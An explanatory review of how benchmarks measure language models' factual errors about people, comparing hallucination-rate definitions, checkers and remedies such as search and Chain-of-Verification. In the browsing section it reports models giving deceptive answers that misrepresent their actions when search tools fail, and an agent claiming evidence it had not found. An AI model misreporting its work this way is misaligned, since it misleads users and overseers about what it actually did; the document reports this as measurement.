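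D-FActScore does not test whether the answer is about the person the user had in mind. An accurate biography of a singer would score 100% even if the user wanted an actress with the same name. When a model wrote about just one of several people in the passages, that person had the most-viewed Wikipedia page only 45% to 55% of the time, so a user can't assume the answer will be about the best-known one.

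### When sources disagree

Sources can also disagree about the same person. *Blind Men and the Elephant* uses such disagreements to build a test called ElephantBench. The researchers chose web documents that a standard quality filter would remove from training text, because such documents contain many rare facts. A language model compared documents that shared a topic or mentioned the same person or event, and marked pairs that contradicted each other on a detail. A second model wrote two questions about each of 4,127 conflicts, one naming the subject and one only describing it.

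Each question had to pass three checks. A language model confirmed that the original documents stated each answer, a program with web search looked for independent support for each answer, and human reviewers examined the evidence. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,094 questions remained, about 13% of the total. They come from 402 conflicts, so many questions test the same conflict in different words.

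The models answered from memory and were told to give every value they recalled if reputable sources differed. They earned full credit only if they gave all the listed answers and no wrong ones. The best of the 32 models, the Chinese open model Kimi K3, did this for 52.4% of the questions. It gave only some of the answers to 45.3% and failed on the other 2.4%. Choosing the best response to each question from all 32 models would raise the full-credit share to only 81.2%.

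Models were more likely to give both accounts when more documents in a public web collection contained the less common one, but not when more documents supported the common one. A model may therefore reliably give the usual date of an actor's debut and still leave out a credible alternative.

However, the fuller answer is sometimes worse. One of the published questions for *Blind Men and the Elephant* asks how old the singer Etta James was when she died, and lists 73 and 71 as answers. She was 73. Another asks for Barack Obama's city of birth and lists both Honolulu and Mombasa, although the Mombasa story is false. A model that answers just "Honolulu" is right but earns only partial credit. The 52.4% therefore measures how often a model recalls both accounts, not how often it is right.

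In other cases, giving both accounts helps the reader. Mother Teresa was born on 26 August 1910, but some sources give 27 August, the date of her baptism. An actor's debut can likewise have both a preview date and an opening date, and a checker that found only the preview date could mark the opening date as an error.

On average, the 32 models gave full-credit answers 30.5% of the time when sources disagreed because of scope or definition, and 18.0% of the time when sources simply reported different things.

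### True claims that do not answer the question

Automatic checkers can also give credit for facts unrelated to the person. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found this problem in VeriScore, which does not check whether a claim is relevant to the question.

The part of the training reward that measures accuracy sometimes gave high scores to answers with little information about the person in question. When the researchers asked one of their trained models for a biography of Alexandre Hohagen, the answer explained that "Alexandre" comes from a Greek name meaning "defender of the people" and that the surname is German, followed by a statement that the model had no specific information about him. This answer scored 0.75, where the maximum is just under 1. An answer about a designer called Diego Suarez scored 0.93 for general remarks about garden designers. An answer about Rangi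 Te Kanawa scored 0.67, mostly for describing the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa.

VeriScore also counted some information twice. For example, it extracted two copies of the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader from one biography and accepted both. In an answer about the singer Mindy Smith, it treated bare song titles as claims and marked them supported. An actor's biography could gain credit in the same way from a list of show titles.

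The researchers measured the effect of irrelevant claims by using a language model to filter them out. For the models that wrote full-length answers, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on factual instructions from AlpacaEval, the collection that contains the Broadway question. These drops probably overstate the effect, because the filter also removed relevant claims. Among claims on which two human annotators agreed, 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim were correct, but only 55% of its decisions to remove one were.

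### How much the choice of checker changes the score

The same study also varied other parts of the evaluation while leaving the models' answers unchanged.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia instead of web search as evidence | Precision on biographies fell by about 20 points for models that wrote full-length answers |
| K, the number of supported facts needed for full recall, raised from 5 to 29 | The original model's F1@K on biographies fell from 0.44 to 0.33 |
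| A different language model as judge of short answers | Up to a third of the labels changed on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions |

The researchers conclude that each of these choices moved the results more than any training method did. This is true of the gains from training, which were small or absent, but not of the losses. One method lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 25 points, whereas changing the judge raised the original model's accuracy by only 5 points. Many of the label changes caused by switching judges must have cancelled each other out.

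The choice of evidence also changed the models' ranking. Two of the trained models had lower precision on biographies than the original model when the checker used web search, but higher precision when it used Wikipedia. Even with the same settings, two runs of the checker extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers.

Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore's label matched theirs for 84% of the claims. VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so about a third of the rejected claims did have support in the evidence.

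If these rates held for all of the original model's biographies, its precision would be about 57% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the claims on which the two researchers disagreed, but it suggests that "supported" labels are much more reliable than "unsupported" ones.

### When the grader and people disagree

OpenAI compared one of its graders with people before using it to evaluate GPT-5. The grader, a language model with web access, extracted claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use and checked them for errors. People who independently judged the same claims agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did, which the company took as a reason to trust it.

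This explanation is plausible, since a person may miss a small error in a date or title. But OpenAI does not report how many disagreements it inspected, how often the grader was right about them, or how often two people agreed. In the 300-claim audit, the two researchers gave the same label to 78% of the claims they both judged against web evidence, so 75% may not be far below human agreement.

Agreement between a grader and people also depends on the mix of true and false claims. If 90% of the claims were true, a grader that accepted everything would agree with perfectly accurate people 90% of the time and never find an error. The 75% figure does not apply directly to OpenAI's two-step check of biographies, which follows a different procedure.

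Automatic graders and human annotators usually agree more when the grader is given the correct answers and doesn't have to find evidence or choose between sources. On ElephantBench, where the automatic judge only had to compare responses with the correct answers, it gave the same grade as human annotators for 90% to 93% of the responses from four leading models.

### A researcher who checked his own biography

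People know facts about their own lives that databases may lack, and *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) uses this to avoid the problem of incomplete records. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, asked language models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false statements himself. He describes himself as not widely known and knows of nobody else with his name. The paper's abstract gives 29 models, but its results table lists 33.

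Thirteen of the 33 models made no false statements. Grok 4 made nine, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, made at least ten. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 made none in August 2025, while GPT-5.1 made two in November.

Many of the errors resemble those in actors' biographies. GPT-4 gave the researcher's birth year as 1978 instead of 1981. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009, but he finished it in 2008. Others credited him with awards he had not won or research tools other people had built. One model said he had created a tool that his former students built, which is much like giving an actor a colleague's role. Because he knew the truth, he could mark all these claims as false without finding a source that contradicted them.

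Monperrus then tested whether language models could find the errors. He gave each model a biography and a list of the false claims he had found across all the biographies, and asked which of those claims the biography contained. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.93, even though it had made four false statements in its own biography of him. GPT-4o mini scored 0.29. The method could save time when many answers repeat the same mistakes, but it can't detect errors that aren't on the list.

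The main results are counts of false statements rather than error rates, so they favour models that write less. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. Qwen3-235B replied that no widely recognised person had that name. Monperrus treats this as a different kind of failure because the reply contained no biography to check.

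With one subject and one prompt, a difference of one or two errors between models is weak evidence that one is more reliable. A researcher with many publications may be easier for models to describe than an actor with two stage credits. A unique name also removes the risk of confusing two people. Readers have to trust the subject's judgement and memory for details that no public record confirms. The paper also prints his correct birth year, university and doctoral supervisor, so future models could learn the answers from it.

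## How often are models wrong about people?

Published error rates for answers about people range from under 4% to almost 90%. They vary partly because the studies test different models and ask about different people, and partly because researchers use "hallucination rate" for several different fractions. The same set of answers can have a rate of 40% in one report and 89% in another.

### One set of answers, three hallucination rates

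A grader marks each reply to SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, as correct, wrong or not attempted. The shares of questions in these three groups are c, w and a, so c + w + a = 1. At least three different fractions are called the hallucination rate.

- w is the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly. OpenAI reports this rate for SimpleQA.
- w/(w + a) leaves out the questions that the model answers correctly. It measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a knowledge test from a company that compares AI models, uses this rate.
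- w/(c + w) leaves out the questions that the model declines. It is the chance that an answer is wrong, given that the model answered at all. Bang and colleagues use it in *HalluLens*.

Without web search, gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined the other 5%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 40% of all questions, 42% (40/95) of the questions it answered, or 89% (40/45) of the questions it did not get right. The table gives all three rates for every model in OpenAI's results.

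| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% | 42% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% | 54% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% | 54% |
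| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% | 74% |

The models gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini got about the same number of questions right. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about two thirds of the rest, whereas o4-mini guessed at almost all of them and so gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

The ranking also depends on which questions are counted. gpt-5-thinking-nano has the second-lowest hallucination rate of the seven models across all questions, but the second-highest across the questions it answered. Someone who already has an answer from gpt-5-thinking-nano should expect it to be wrong about three times in four on questions like these. Someone choosing a model for a task where unanswered questions do no harm might still prefer it to GPT-4o, which gave more wrong answers in total.

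To convert one rate into another, one also needs the model's accuracy. If h is the rate among questions not answered correctly, then

w = h(1 − c)

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, h is 33% and c is 22%, so w is 0.33 × 0.78, or 26%. Readers can't work out w from a headline that gives only the 33%.

None of these percentages describes ordinary use, because SimpleQA uses questions selected for being difficult for GPT-4, which tends to produce high error rates. Many of the questions mention people, but the test isn't specifically about them.

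### PersonQA

OpenAI built a test called PersonQA from publicly available facts about people. In its April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the company reported hallucination rates on the test of 16% for the older model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. The result drew attention because o3 was more capable than o1 but hallucinated about twice as often.

OpenAI explained o4-mini's result by saying that smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, which leads to more correct claims and more false ones, and said the cause needed more research. The accuracy figures fit this account, since o3 answered 59% of the questions correctly and o1 answered 47%.

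If OpenAI divides by all questions here too, o1 declined 37% of them and o3 declined 8%. The share of correct answers was then 12 percentage points higher for o3 than for o1, and the share of wrong answers was 17 points higher. Most of o3's additional answers were wrong, as one would expect if o1 had been declining the questions it was least sure of. o3 scores higher than o1, 59 to 47, if each right answer earns a point and nothing else counts, but lower, 26 to 31, if each wrong answer also loses a point.

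OpenAI has not published PersonQA's questions, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the people are, how many of them are performers, or whether the questions are about prizes and dates or easier facts like occupations. They also can't run the test on other companies' models. PersonQA is good evidence that a newer model can be wrong about people more often than an older one, but we can't infer much from a rate of 33% on unpublished questions about how a model would do on a question about a minor actor.

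### Biographies written from memory

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on FActScore's requests for biographies and on LongFact's requests for detailed answers about concepts and about particular objects, which include people and places. Browsing was switched off, so the models had to write from memory. The percentages are shares of claims that OpenAI's o3-based checker judged wrong.

| Model | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
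|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% | 3.1% | 7.8% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |

These figures agree with OpenAI's statement that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on all three sets of prompts. On biographies, o3's error rate was about 6.5 times that of gpt-5-thinking. In a biography with 30 claims, an error rate of 3.7% means about one wrong claim, 24.2% about seven and 37.7% about eleven.

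Every model did worst on biographies, with error rates two to five times as high as on LongFact's objects. The checker was the same, so the difference probably comes from the subjects and the kinds of detail in biographies. A biography calls for dates, places, employers and prizes, most of them arbitrary facts, while a description of a concept can stay general.

GPT-4o was wrong on 52% of SimpleQA questions and o3 on 46%, but in biographies o3's error rate was more than four times GPT-4o's. This difference is harder to explain. One possible reason is that a short question fixes which fact the model must supply, while a model writing a biography can choose which facts to include. It can keep its error rate down by saying that an actress worked on the stage for many years without giving the year she started. OpenAI's remark that o3 makes more claims fits this explanation, but the company does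 not report how many claims each model made per biography or how many requests each declined, so the explanation remains a guess. A checker's bias towards its own output can't explain the gap, because o3 checked its own biographies and still marked about a quarter of their claims as wrong.

The low rate for gpt-5-thinking is also an average across well-known and little-known people, and OpenAI does not publish separate results for each group. In the 2023 FActScore study, the biographies that models wrote of the least-known people were by far the least accurate. The error rate for a minor stage actor is therefore likely to be above 3.7%, but nobody outside OpenAI can calculate by how much.

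### Dates, relations and places

Models get some kinds of fact about a person wrong much more often than others. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, to fill in six fields for each of 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The names came from Wikidata, and most are unfamiliar even to people who have studied philosophy. The model received them in batches of 20. Boudourides checked each value against Wikidata and, if it did not match, against DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. The results cover the 1,527 philosophers whose records could be paired with the model's replies.

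| Field | Values the model gave | Share found in neither database |
|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | 1,204 | 40.4% |
| Date of death | 1,076 | 73.1% |
| Date of birth | 1,085 | 73.3% |
| Place of birth | 1,134 | 80.3% |
| Field of work | 1,930 | 80.3% |
| Influences | 424 | 89.6% |

Citizenship came out best, probably for the reason that Mallen and colleagues suggested, that a name often gives away the country.

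The 73.3% is a share of the birth dates the model gave. It left the date blank for about 440 philosophers, so the figure corresponds to about 52% of all the people in the test. The matching rule was also strict, requiring two of the year, month and day to agree. Wikidata gives the birth date of the historian of philosophy Kuno Fischer as 23 July 1824, and the model gave 22 April 1824. That counts as a complete miss, although the year was right. Some of the 73.3% are probably errors of this sort, which would do little harm in a list of debut years.

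The comparison is weaker still for influences. The model named Franz Brentano as an influence on the philosopher and psychologist Carl Stumpf, who was Brentano's student, but the answer failed to match because Wikidata lists only Bernard Bolzano. Wikidata lists no influences for Fischer, so the model's answers of Hegel and Kant counted against it, though both are reasonable because Fischer wrote about them at length. Boudourides accepts that an unmatched value is not necessarily false, and the 89.6% may reflect gaps in the databases as much as invention by the model. Dates are better evidence because a person has only one date of birth and the databases usually record it.

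*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on a wider range of subjects. It turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata into questions for GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba. In English, GPT-4o was wrong 22.4% of the time and Qwen 27.8%. GPT-4o's errors varied by the kind of fact.

| Kind of fact | GPT-4o's error rate in English |
|---|---|
| Dates and times | 34.2% |
| Relations, such as who married whom | 31.7% |
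| Quantities | 16.5% |
| Geography | 12.8% |

Both models declined fewer than 3% of the questions, so the error rate is almost the same whether it is calculated over all questions or only those answered. Calculating it over only the questions that were answered wrongly or declined would raise GPT-4o's rate from 22.4% to at least 88%.

A Broadway debut combines the two most error-prone kinds of fact, a performer's link to a production and a date. But not all the questions in this test were about people, since places and organisations are also common in the underlying collection. This may explain why geography was GPT-4o's best subject while birthplaces were among gpt-4.1-mini's worst, because it is much easier to know which country a city is in than which village a little-known philosopher was born in.

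GPT-4o's error rate was also higher in languages with less text available, rising to 35.7% in a middle group and 44.1% in the group with the least. Models may therefore make more errors about an actor who worked mainly in a smaller language than about an equally obscure American, at least when the user asks in that language.

### Knowing who someone is without knowing the details

A wrong biography can describe the wrong person or give wrong details about the right one. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured these errors separately in *KGHaluBench*. They picked Wikidata entries at random, including people, businesses and paintings, and asked 25 models for a short overview of each that included three specified facts. In their example, about the actor Robin Williams, the facts are his occupation, birthplace and children. An automatic checker first compared each answer with a description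 of the subject to see whether the model was writing about the right thing. If it was, the program then checked the three facts.

About 55% of the answers attempted by models with 8 to 32 billion parameters did not match the subject's description, compared with about 12% for the larger commercial models. The larger models also failed on fewer individual facts, but the difference was much smaller, at about 25 percentage points. GPT-5 described the wrong thing in 8.2% of its attempts, and when it had the right subject, it still failed on 23.9% of the requested facts. About 40% of the stronger models' answers had exactly one failed fact out of three.

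Errors in answers of that kind are hard to catch. Readers can easily see the mistake if a model describes a singer as a football club, but an overview that gets Williams's occupation and birthplace right gives them some reason to trust what it adds about his children.

The failure rate for facts counts facts the model left out, so it overstates how often the models made false statements. Robertson and colleagues' checker agreed with human judges on 79% of its decisions about the subject and 88% of those about facts, so small gaps between models don't deserve much weight. GPT-5 mini, for example, described the wrong thing in 7.7% of its attempts, slightly less often than GPT-5. But GPT-5 mini also declined half of the questions, compared with a tenth for GPT-5, and presumably declined the ones it would have found hardest.

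FActScore, FactNet, KGHaluBench and the test on philosophers all draw their subjects from Wikipedia or Wikidata. *WildHallucinations* (Zhao, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) instead took 7,919 names and topics from real chatbot conversations and used web pages to check what 15 models wrote about them. Half had no Wikipedia page, and the models consistently hallucinated more about those. The models are now old, but the finding suggests that tests built on Wikipedia underestimate errors about the many stage actors who have no page.

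*HalluLens* addresses the risk that a model scores well on a public test by remembering questions and answers that ended up in its training text. Bang and colleagues generate new questions from Wikipedia for their short-answer test. They also report how often a model declines to answer alongside how often its answers are wrong, so a reader can see whether a low error rate comes from answering correctly or from declining often.

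### What forced guesses measure

According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Google made this benchmark by cutting SimpleQA to 1,000 questions, removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. It is not a test about people either, since about 20% of the answers are people and 22% are dates, while art accounts for 15% of the questions and music for 10%. A question whose answer is a person, such as who won a given prize, also requires the model to recall a name from a fact, which is the reverse of answering a question about that person's career.

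Google's own score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In the notation used above, the combined F1 score is

F1 = 2c/(1 + c + w)

On the older SimpleQA results, this formula gives gpt-5-thinking-mini a score of 0.30 and o4-mini a score of 0.24. Although o4-mini is more accurate, it scores lower because the formula gives some credit for declining to answer instead of guessing wrongly.

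Epoch AI, a research group that runs the test itself, reports plain accuracy. In August 2026 it also began telling models with every question that a wrong answer carries no penalty and asking for their best guess. Without this instruction, models had declined questions at such different rates that their scores were hard to compare. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. With the instruction, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1% among the models Epoch AI retested.

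Telling a model to answer every question is a sensible way to find out how much it has stored. But the results can't be used to measure how readily it invents things, because a model that follows the instruction gets every question either right or wrong. If a model scored 70%, it would be wrong on close to 30% of all questions and close to 100% of the questions it did not get right, and neither figure would show what it does when a user asks normally. One short instruction could remove most refusals across the models, so Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals were not a fixed consequence of what it knew.

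### The most accurate model is not the most cautious

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) has 6,000 difficult questions, which models can decline to answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a declined question counts as zero. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best score was only slightly above zero. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score because it guessed less.

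Scores have risen a great deal since then. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind with 43. The following month it released version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the new version with 54 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

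Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Since its score is 46, it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That is 22 of the 32 percentage points it did not get right, a hallucination rate of about 69% by the definition that Artificial Analysis uses. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures are the score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy c therefore has to satisfy

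c − 0.11(1 − c) = 0.54

which gives c ≈ 0.59.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also gives over four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon declines most of the questions it can't answer. Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

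Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. Its score is not among the three highest, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. A model can even have a low hallucination rate and be nearly useless. On the September version, the lowest rate was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model of that size can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined almost all of them.

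Models probably did not get these results by memorising the questions. Artificial Analysis published only a tenth of the original questions, and across 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1, scores on the public and private questions were almost identical. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, science, and the humanities and social sciences, but none of these six areas is devoted to people or entertainment. The test is therefore good evidence of how current models behave at the limits of their knowledge, but weaker evidence of how often they get details about a person wrong, such as the date of a debut.

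The figures that companies publish about their own models also need careful reading. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%. Archived copies show that the figure was 2% by late afternoon, as Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) describes. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. The change could well be a correction, but it raised the reported improvement over the older model from threefold to almost fivefold without any change to either model.

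OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on conversations that users had flagged for errors and includes no counterpart to PersonQA. These conversations come from real use, which is an advantage over trivia questions. But users can flag only the mistakes they notice, and most would miss a false credit for a little-known actor.

### Tests with credits and awards

There seems to be no public benchmark devoted to stage credits or theatre awards, but two tests that ask for lists come fairly close. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) measures how complete a model's answers are to questions that involve several steps and ambiguous names. Its instructions for human graders include sample questions about which directors worked with Saoirse Ronan on at least two films, and which actors won an Oscar after working with Steven Spielberg. To answer the Spielberg question, a model has to combine cast lists with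 award years and put them in the right order, much as it would for a question about actors who won a Tony after a Broadway debut.

ListQA is the more useful of the two for current models. About two fifths of its questions are about films and other entertainment. To answer one of them, a model must list the stunt awards that *John Wick: Chapter 4* was nominated for in 2023 and 2024, with the recipient and result for each. The correct answer has four entries: two wins, one nomination and one runner-up place. The recipient is the film in some entries and a pair of named people in another. A model's answer could be right that the film did well with stunt awards and still get most of these details wrong.

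Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found that every model did better on timeless facts than on questions limited to a range of years. Most of their questions fall between 2017 and 2024, and text about recent years has had less time to accumulate, so the scores may be lower than they would be for older awards. The correct answers to each question come from a single Wikipedia table, so if the table omits a minor prize, a model that correctly names it loses points.

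The main ListQA score also can't be converted into a hallucination rate, because both missing and false answers lower it. If five people won a prize and a model names two of them and nobody else, its F1 score is 2 × 2/(2 + 5), or 57%. If another model names four of the five and adds five people who never won, its score is 2 × 4/(9 + 5), which is also 57%. GPT-5.4 scored 36.5% from memory, so its lists are far from correct and complete, but we can't tell from the score how many false names or prizes they contain. The test also gives no credit for declining to answer.

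## What reduces these errors, and at what cost?

Web search can supply facts that a model never stored, so it is the most direct remedy for errors about little-known people. Without search, a model can check its own draft, and developers can train it to leave out claims it is likely to get wrong. Neither method supplies missing facts, and both usually reduce the number of correct claims or answers.

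### From a question to an answer with search

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a simple search system to correct a model's answers.

1. An embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, converts every passage in a copy of Wikipedia.
2. The embedding model converts the question too, and a search program picks the three passages with the most similar numbers.
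3. The system adds these passages to a prompt that contains the question and a draft answer from memory.
4. A language model corrects the draft.

A chatbot with web search can also write its own queries, open the pages it finds and search again. To work out when a minor actor made her debut, it might find her name in a cast list and then look up the production's opening night. Once the right page is in the prompt, the model only has to read the date, which is much easier than recalling it.

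### Biographies with browsing switched on

OpenAI also ran its biography test with browsing switched on. The table compares the shares of wrong claims.

| Model | From memory | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing cut the error rate of both models by about three quarters. With browsing, o3 would make between one and two errors in a biography with 30 claims, and gpt-5-thinking would make about one error in every three such biographies. Even without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 did with it.

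OpenAI also found that gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors than o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. Its share of wrong claims was 65% lower, and it had 78% fewer responses with at least one major error.

A model with a search tool may still invent an answer when the tool fails. OpenAI tested this by disabling browsing tools or making them return error codes. It classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's actions or reasoning. A confident answer from a chatbot with search therefore does not prove that the chatbot found a page.

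### Little-known people are harder to find

Search works less well for obscure subjects. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that searches Wikipedia and Wikidata to answer questions about pictures of people and other subjects.

| Monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 74.3% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2% |
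| Fewer than 100 | 41.2% |

The researchers also sorted 1,200 failures by hand. In 26% of them, the subject was missing from the text the system searched. In another 12%, the text covered the subject but the search missed it. The system found the right passage and still answered wrongly in only 8%. The open web covers more people than Wikipedia does, but search engines can't find information recorded only in print, such as a debut listed in a printed programme.

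Search programs can also work poorly on rare names. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier tests using simple questions made from Wikidata facts. In those tests, embedding-based search, which compares meanings, did far worse than BM25, an older method that matches words. The embedding models did well mainly on names that were common in their training data. Word matching may therefore find a little-known actor's page that embedding-based search misses.

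Even when a search returns pages, they may be about the wrong person. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of failures by search agents, gives an example from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model. The task was to find a person's surname from clues that included a degree in economics and a past dream of living in America. Based on one search result, the model guessed that the person was a South Sudanese economist and put "South Sudanese economist" into its next query. It then wrote that the results clearly pointed to one man, although it had not yet found the 2016 statement described in the question. A search for an actor could go wrong in the same way if the model took a namesake's credit from the first results and used it in later queries.

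Names can also outweigh good evidence that two people are different. In *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), models had to decide whether historical records from the Mongol world described the same person. A Qwen model was right 94.4% of the time when the researchers hid the names. When they restored the names, it made 13 errors, all of which merged two different people. It had kept the people apart in ten of those cases when the names were hidden. In some cases, it merged the records even though its explanation mentioned conflicting dates or roles. A chatbot has to make the same decision when it finds two performers with the same name, although the study did not test web search.

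A model can also copy a mistake from a web page, such as Wikipedia's error about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards. Such errors may be missing from the 1.0% figure for gpt-5-thinking, because OpenAI's checker also searched the web and could have relied on the same incorrect page.

The people in OpenAI's biography test are also fairly notable. *PolitNuggets* (2026) instead tests whether agents can find events in political figures' careers that their Wikipedia pages leave out. Each event consists of a role, an organisation and a period. Within a fixed search budget, the agent tries to maximise

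recall = |P ∩ (G \ W)| / |G \ W|

Recall here is the fraction of career events missing from a person's Wikipedia page that an agent finds. If an actor has had 12 stage jobs and Wikipedia lists five, an agent that finds four of the other seven has a recall of 57%. Repeating the jobs on the Wikipedia page does not raise recall. But because invented jobs do not lower it, a test of this kind also needs to measure precision.

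### Checking a draft with separate questions

A model often answers a narrow question correctly after getting the same fact wrong in a list. In 2023, Dhuliawala and colleagues based a method called Chain-of-Verification on this observation.

1. The model writes a draft, for example one that dates an actress's Broadway debut to 1994.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "When did she make her Broadway debut?"
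3. It answers each question separately, without seeing the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a revised version.

On questions about people of a given profession from a given city, the best version of the method raised Llama 65B's precision from 17% to 36%. Wrong names per answer fell from an average of 2.95 to 0.68, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On lists based on Wikipedia categories, precision rose from 12% to 22%.

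Biographies lost fewer correct claims. Their FActScore rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. By a rough calculation from these figures, the average biography lost about four wrong facts and half a correct one.

The gain depended on leaving the draft out of the prompt when the model answered the questions. When the model wrote and answered the questions in the same prompt as the draft, the score for biographies was only 60.8%, apparently because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Answering each question in a separate prompt raised the score to 63.7%, and adding a comparison with the draft raised it to 71.4%. Open questions also gave higher precision than yes-or-no questions on the category lists (22% against 19%). ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true, so "When did she make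 her debut?" is a better check than "Did she make her debut in 1994?"

The full method takes 33 model calls for an answer with 15 claims and one question per claim: a draft, a plan, 15 answers to the questions, 15 comparisons and a final version.

These results are for a model from 2023, and the method can only draw on what the model has stored. If training left the model no usable record of a debut, asking about it separately produces another guess. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, still did better on the rarest facts. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can confirm wrong answers when it has no outside information, so the paper combines the method with search.

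A later test of a related method, Self-Refine, found little benefit. In *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), two small reasoning models criticised and rewrote their own answers to 300 SimpleQA questions. The share of wrong answers fell from 76.3% to 74.0% in one model and from 78.0% to 77.3% in the other. Self-Refine does not ask the model separate questions, so this is not a direct test of Chain-of-Verification. But the two models could answer very few of the questions to begin with, and rewriting a guess does not provide a missing fact.

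### Training on the best-supported answers

Developers can also change what training rewards. Lin and colleagues designed a method called FLAME after finding that training a model on biographies based on retrieved documents made it less accurate. For instructions that ask for facts, they trained the model on answers the base model generated, so that the examples contained less information that was new to it.

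For preference training, FLAME sampled several answers to each such instruction and checked their claims. The answer with the largest share of supported claims became the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share the rejected one. Pairs that differed greatly in how well they followed the instruction were discarded. FLAME raised the FActScore of Llama-2 70B's biographies to 47.9%, from 42.3% with standard training. On general instructions, an automated judge preferred FLAME's answers over those from standard training 51.2% of the time.

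Ranking whole answers gives little information about which sentence was wrong. *FactAlign* (Huang and Chen, 2024) therefore also labels individual sentences, and counts a sentence as good only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. It scores whole answers by F1@K, with K set to 100.

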